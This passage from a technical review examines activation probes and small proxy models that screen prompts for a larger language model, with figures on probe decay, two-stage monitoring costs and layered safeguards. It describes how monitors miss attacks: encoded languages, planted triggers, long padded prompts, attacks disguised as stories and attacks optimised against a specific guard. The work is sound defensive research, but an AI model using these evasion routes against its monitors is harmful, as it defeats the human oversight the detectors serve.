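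One of their experiments is closer to what a proxy has to do, because it tests how well a model predicts existing text. They found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B and in OLMo-3-7B for each of ten preferences and emotions. They pushed each model along its own directions and measured whether it became better at predicting text that expressed the same trait. Each model improved reliably on text it had written itself but less consistently on the other model's text, and pushing OLMo along its own directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Two OLMo models with different later training did much better on each other's text, which is another reason to choose a proxy from the target's family.

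The signal in the numbers can still be quite simple. Tang and colleagues generated random number sequences that matched the biased teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone who knew what to look for could have found much of the signal in Pythia's numbers by counting how often each one appeared. Again, the text contains the information, but it affects one model far more than another.

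All of this work uses model-written text, and the preferences appear only after training on thousands of examples. The work therefore doesn't show that a single prompt containing such a signal could influence the target without affecting the proxy.

#### Detectors that go out of date

Further training can also break a probe on the same model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned small sets of added weights to make the model follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove private details from text.

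AUROC fell by at least 5 points in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. It ended below 70% in about 14% of the fine-tuned cases and in none of the quantised ones. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 5 points for 57% of the probes for private information, 36% of those for harmful prompts, and 8% of those that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound alarming. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 2.4 points, but the median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 points.

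Fine-tuning had mostly changed how the activations encoded the information without removing it. In a subset of cases, new probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit maps from the updated activations back to the original ones, then applied the old probes. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired once it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 70%. The result of He and colleagues shows that updates don't always break a probe.

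This problem affects probes that read the target's activations, including transferred probes. An unchanged proxy keeps the same activations, so its probe does not go out of date in this way. However, the probe's predictions about the target's responses can still become outdated, because fine-tuning may change what the target refuses or answers correctly. After such an update, a detector of harmful prompts would remain valid, but a predictor of compliance would need new labels.

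Turning a base model into its chat version is a larger change of the same kind. Mitra (2026) reported in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that a probe trained on chat models transferred only partly to their base versions, but has since found errors in the evaluation code and says the paper's experimental results are not supported.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A probe can also miss an attack because its training data contained nothing like it. Probes on the target's own activations have the same problem, so such a miss isn't evidence that the proxy understands less than the target. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), probes predicted whether a jailbreak would work on the model they read. They were 70% to over 80% accurate on attack types in their training data, but usually averaged below 70% on types left out of it.

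In such cases, a few new examples may be enough to correct the classifier. Verma and colleagues trained OMNIGUARD only on ordinary English prompts, then tested it on requests that appeared inside program code. Adding fewer than five examples of the new format raised its accuracy from close to 50% to nearly 100%. Llama-3.3-70B evidently already represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the classifier had not learned to use it.

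The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar data can matter more than the choice of model. Each of their six detectors read the model it was meant to protect, and all six had an AUROC at least 13 points lower on the mixed test set than on the other three. The average AUROC over all four sets differed by only about 5 points between the best model and the worst.

Researchers need a control before they attribute a missed attack to a small proxy. The simplest is a probe trained on the target's activations, with the same examples and the same allowed false-positive rate. If that probe also misses the attack, a weak proxy is not the main explanation. Researchers who can't access the target could use a large open model for the comparison, though its training will differ from the target's.

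It also helps to add a few examples of the new attack and retrain the probe on the proxy. The new training data should also include harmless inputs in the same format, or the probe may learn only to flag the format. For example, a probe that flagged every message in an unfamiliar code would catch all the harmful ones but also flag the harmless ones. The table shows the results to expect if a detector missed a harmful request for a single reason.

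| Cause of the miss | Probe on the target, same training data | Probe on the proxy, after new examples | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker understanding | Detects the harm | Still misses most of it | A more capable proxy |
| Different training | Detects the harm | Still misses most of it | A proxy with similar training |
| Unfamiliar attack | Misses the harm | Detects it | More varied training data |

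Real cases can combine these causes. For example, a planted trigger may be meaningless to the proxy and also unlike the inputs used to train a probe on the target. The comparison with the target's own probe is also useful for transferred probes. The transferred maths probes failed on GPT-OSS-20B, but a probe trained on that model's own labels worked.

### How recall falls when attackers adapt

A detector's overall recall depends on how many attacks only the target understands. Let s be their share of all attacks. Then

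overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on attacks both models understand + s × recall on attacks only the target understands

Suppose, using invented figures, that the proxy's detector catches 95% of the attacks that both models understand and 10% of those that only the target understands.

| Share that only the target understands | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 86.5% |
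| 50% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 18.5% |

A benchmark of mostly plain English attacks would resemble the second row. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 would be ones that only the target understands, and the detector would catch 933 in total, compared with 950 if the proxy understood every attack. That difference is easy to overlook, even though the detector would miss nine out of ten of the attacks that only the target understands.

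Once attackers notice that attacks only the target model understands are working, they have a reason to use more of them. The target may handle such inputs less well than plain English, which reduces the advantage but need not remove it. Suppose the target complies with 20% of the attacks that both models understand and 10% of those that only it understands, regardless of whether the detector catches them. If the detector misses 5% of the first kind, an attack of that kind gets past it and works 5% × 20% = 1% of the time, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. If it misses 90% of the second kind, the figure is 90% × 10% = 9%, or about 11 attempts. Many participants in the LLMail-Inject contest made more attempts than that against a single defence.

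The share s in a benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the share in use, so developers should report recall separately for the two groups. They could sort the inputs by prompting both models to translate or restate each one and checking the answers. This would identify unfamiliar languages and codes, but it would miss a planted trigger, because the proxy can restate the phrase correctly without being able to predict its effect on the target.

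Lowering the threshold catches more of these attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. If the proxy can't distinguish harmful from harmless text in some language, the detector will flag both at the same rate. A recall of 10% then means a false-positive rate of 10%, and raising recall to 90% would block 90% of harmless messages in that language. That may be acceptable for an artificial code that few people use for ordinary purposes, but for a natural language it would keep most speakers from using the model.

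## Is a proxy better than a text classifier or the target's own activations?

A developer who wants to screen prompts for a large model has two main alternatives to a proxy. One is a probe on the target's own activations, which is only possible for someone who runs the target. The other is a text classifier, which anyone can use. The text classifier is a fair comparison for a proxy because both receive only the text.

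### What the target's own activations offer

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that reuse a large Claude model's computations with separate classifiers built from smaller models. The researchers trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test prompts included disguised versions of dangerous questions and successful attacks from people hired to break an earlier defence. The researchers scored performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

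| Detector on the large model | Extra cost, share of the large model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe on every token, highest running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the last token of an added question about harm | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
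| Final layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | About level with a separate classifier costing 25% |

The compute figures are rough illustrations because Anthropic keeps the models' designs confidential. The separate classifiers were small models fine-tuned from end to end, so the study did not include a probe on a frozen small model, the usual form of proxy reading. Even so, to match a probe on the target, which adds almost no compute, a proxy has to do as well as a fine-tuned classifier at least 2% of the target's size.

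The comparison may be somewhat unfair to small models, which could have improved with more training data. It also didn't include direct attacks on the detectors. Cunningham and colleagues caution that probes might be more vulnerable to such attacks than separate classifiers, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

Using a small model as a proxy takes far more computation than probing the target's own activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running one token through a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 8 billion. Using the smaller model as a proxy would therefore take about 20,000 times as much computation as the probe, and would add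 about 15% to the computation the target needs to process the prompt.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do real harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six varied collections, including medical transcripts and discussions of mental health. The best probes had an average AUROC above 91%, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and took roughly a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught about 43% of the high-stakes cases, while Llama-70B prompted to act as a monitor caught about 55%.

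A proxy doesn't share that saving in computation because, as McKenzie and colleagues state, the saving assumes that the target produces the activations anyway. Running a probe on an 8-billion-parameter proxy takes about as much computation as having an 8-billion-parameter monitor read the same prompt, so the proxy would have to be more accurate or more convenient to be worth using. One convenience is that a single pass through the proxy can supply activations to many probes, such as those for harm, injected instructions and difficulty.

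Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting raised the probes' average AUROC from 91% to 94%. Adding 256 raised it above 97%, higher than any monitor in the comparison.

### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues studied what happens when inputs differ from the training data. They used only fairly short prompts to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the test prompts were padded with computer code to nearly a million tokens. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten an attack as part of a story.

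| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe that adds the highest token scores from 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
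| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to classify | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores over the whole prompt fails because it dilutes the signal. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it gets about 0.01% of the weight in the average. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but then a single harmless token can cause a false alarm. Averaging over short windows and taking the highest of those averages worked much better. Kramár and colleagues also fixed the problem by training on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

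A proxy would face the same problem and might have others. It may not accept prompts as long as the target can, and it may handle long prompts less well. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the prompted models, missed more than half of the long attacks.

The right-hand column shows that the ten-token probe missed 42.5% of the attacks in stories, about twice as many as Flash did when it read the text. So a probe on the target's activations does not necessarily detect attacks better than a capable model that reads the prompt. In the LLMail-Inject contest, a language model that judged the text also stopped more teams than TaskTracker did.

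### Is a proxy more than a reader of the text?

A proxy's activations seem to help with routing. Milios and Pal's scout predicted success better than a text-embedding model of the same size. For harmful prompts, the size of the advantage over a text classifier depends heavily on the test and the classifier.

The text classifier Tsatsos used for comparison was trained on the words and letter sequences in only 450 prompts, so it was not a strong baseline. The probes' mistakes suggest that they were partly detecting alarming subjects. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions and 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark.

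*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes stronger text classifiers. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. After the model had written the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about a logic puzzle, a probe on its activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Three text classifiers also predicted whether the answer would be correct. Two used the prompt and those 48 tokens, and the third, DeBERTa, used only the tokens.

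| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 75.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 77.0% |

The probe's lead over word frequencies and Qwen suggests that the activations contain a good deal of information that can't be learned from the text, but the probe has no such lead over DeBERTa. However, DeBERTa's result depended heavily on how the study graded answers. When the study used the first conclusion stated in each answer instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 52.3%, while the probe's was 77.7%.

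On a second set of puzzles, the probe had to distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, so it could not rely on differences in puzzle difficulty. The probe ranked 74% of 73 such pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the word-frequency classifier and 72% for DeBERTa. The activations gave no advantage over simple text features. A developer should therefore compare a proxy with several text classifiers, including at least one fine-tuned model, before concluding that its activations provide information that text classifiers miss.

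A related control measures what a probe adds to a monitor that already reads the text. Parrack and colleagues proposed it in 2025 under the name "black-to-white boost", as Denamganaï (2026) describes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*:

boost = performance with the text and the probe's score − performance with the text alone

A probe's boost is the improvement from adding its score to a monitor that otherwise uses only the text. If the score raises the monitor's AUROC from 90% to 91%, the boost is one point, even if the probe reaches 89% by itself. Parrack and colleagues found only a weak boost from deception probes, and it was negative on the one dataset where the text was enough to determine whether a statement was true.

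Denamganaï argues that activations can give a monitor an advantage only on questions the text doesn't answer, such as what the model is planning. This assumes a monitor that extracts all the information in the text, but real monitors miss some of it. Even so, only the target's activations could reveal a plan that appears nowhere in the text, because they depend on the target's weights. A proxy can help only by extracting more from the text than the monitor does.

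### The arithmetic of two-stage monitoring

A developer can also combine detectors. In two-stage monitoring, a cheap detector checks every prompt and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate one, which makes the final decision. For a first stage with cost c₁ and recall r₁, and a second stage with cost c₂,

average cost per prompt = c₁ + f × c₂

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

where f is the share of prompts that reach the second stage and r₂ is the share of attacks caught among those that reach it. Since r₂ can't exceed 100%, overall recall can't exceed r₁. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the same point about a system in which a language model checks the alerts from a website security scanner.

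Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, including 1,000 attacks (all figures here are invented). A proxy costs $0.05 per thousand prompts, and a language-model judge costs $1. The judge catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts it checks. At one threshold, the proxy catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. At a lower threshold, it catches 98% and wrongly flags 20%.

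| Arrangement | Prompts the judge reads | Daily cost | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 9,990 | 50 |
| Proxy at 5% false positives, then judge | 50,850 | $101 | 500 | 145 |
| Same proxy, then a perfect judge | 50,850 | $101 | 0 | 100 |
| Proxy at 20% false positives, then judge | 200,780 | $251 | 1,998 | 69 |

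With the first threshold, the proxy passes 900 attacks and 49,950 harmless prompts to the judge. About 98% of the prompts it flags are harmless, so it could not be used to block prompts by itself, but using it to choose what the judge reads cuts the cost by about 90%. However, 95 more attacks succeed each day than if the judge read everything. Even a perfect judge would miss 100 attacks, because the proxy doesn't pass them on. Lowering the proxy's threshold prevents most of the additional successful attacks but costs two and a half times as much.

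If the proxy's recall is only 10% on a kind of attack it can't read, 905 of 1,000 such attacks get through, although the judge would have caught 950 if it had checked all 1,000.

The table's figures also hold only if the judge's false alarms are unrelated to the proxy's. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, warns that this is often untrue when both stages use models from the same family. In the worst case, the judge and the proxy flag the same harmless prompts, and the number blocked in the second row rises from 500 to 9,990.

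### Two-stage systems in practice

An earlier version of the Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran a small, separate classifier on every conversation as a first stage, then sent about 10% of traffic to a second-stage classifier three times its size. The small classifier used about 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a linear probe on the target's activations, along with changes to the second stage, reduced total compute about eightfold.

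In a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on this system, compared with five in 569,000 on the version with the small model. These counts are too low to show that using the probe instead of the small model made the system safer, but they don't suggest that it made the system less safe.

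The final score for an escalated conversation weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%, so the probe helps both to select the conversation and to judge it. A proxy's score could be used in the same way.

Another design uses two thresholds, passing prompts that score below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one, and sending only the uncertain ones in between to the judge. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. In an example from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a margin of 0.05 around a threshold of 0.15 sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the next stage, while a margin of 0.15 sends scores from zero to 0.30. A wider band catches more of the first stage's mistakes but uses more compute, and harmful prompts that score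 below the band still get through.

### When a 1% false-alarm rate becomes 26%

The arithmetic depends on the false-positive rate staying roughly where the developer set it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set the threshold of a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe also flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, which resemble the benchmark's harmful prompts, and 15% of another collection of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

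If the proxy's false-positive rate in the invented example rose from 5% to 26%, the judge would have to read about 261,000 prompts a day, and the cost would triple to $311. The service could afford that for a while. But if the proxy blocked prompts directly, it would refuse about a quarter of harmless prompts.

Setting a new threshold restores the false-positive rate but can't separate prompts whose scores overlap. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes that rank harmful requests above harmless ones on the same topic, but whose scores overlap between topics. For example, a harmful request about explosives might score 0.9 and its harmless counterpart 0.8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 0.5 and its counterpart 0.4. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the fraud request also blocks the harmless question about explosives. A developer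 should therefore check the false-positive rate separately for each kind of traffic, especially for people such as security researchers who have good reasons to ask alarming questions.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Some systems let any one of several detectors block a prompt, so an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

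p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors miss 10% and 5% of attacks and either one can block a prompt, 0.5% of attacks get past both when their misses are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 3.8% get through, not much better than the 5% that the stronger detector misses alone. When both detectors have to flag a prompt before the system blocks it, a miss by either one lets the attack through, so overlapping misses do no extra damage.

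Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model and probes on two layers of the target, against attacks optimised for each safeguard. They also attacked four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. For example, the two probes together let through 75%, while the better one alone let through 73%.

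The main reason is that most of these safeguards barely affected the attacks. One probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts the attack search optimised against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that the safeguards shared a particular blind spot. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model succeeded on largely the same requests. Much of the overlap between the safeguards' failures therefore came from some requests being easier to get answered than others.

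The guard model was the exception and let through only 3% of the attacks. But when another language model rewrote the requests, using about a thirtieth of the search effort, 19% got past the guard. The best layer against one kind of attack can be much weaker against another, so developers need to test the assembled system with more than one kind.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combining a probe on the target with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. A proxy, like the classifier, is a separate model, so its scores may correlate more with an existing text judge's than a target probe's would. A developer can check this by counting how many of the judge's misses the proxy catches at the same false-positive rate.

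### Which option suits which developer

An operator who runs the target should normally start with a probe on the target's activations, which adds almost no computation and can reflect the target's own state. A proxy becomes worthwhile if the operator has to decide before the target starts, needs to choose between several targets, or replaces the target so often that maintaining its probes is a burden. It can also supplement the target's probe if tests show that it catches attacks the probe misses.

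A developer who can't access the target's activations has to choose between a proxy and a text classifier. A fine-tuned text classifier suits a single, stable task with plenty of labelled examples. A proxy is more attractive when labels are scarce, when the categories change often, or when one forward pass has to serve several detectors. If a word-frequency classifier or a text embedding does as well as the proxy at the required false-positive rate, it is the better choice because it is simpler and often needs less compute.

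A strong language-model judge should read everything when traffic is low or a single miss could do serious harm. At higher volumes, a first stage that uses less compute makes sense if its recall stays high on the unusual attacks that the judge could catch. The developer should set the first stage's threshold based on the recall they need, and plan for the judge to handle more false alarms than the first tests suggest.
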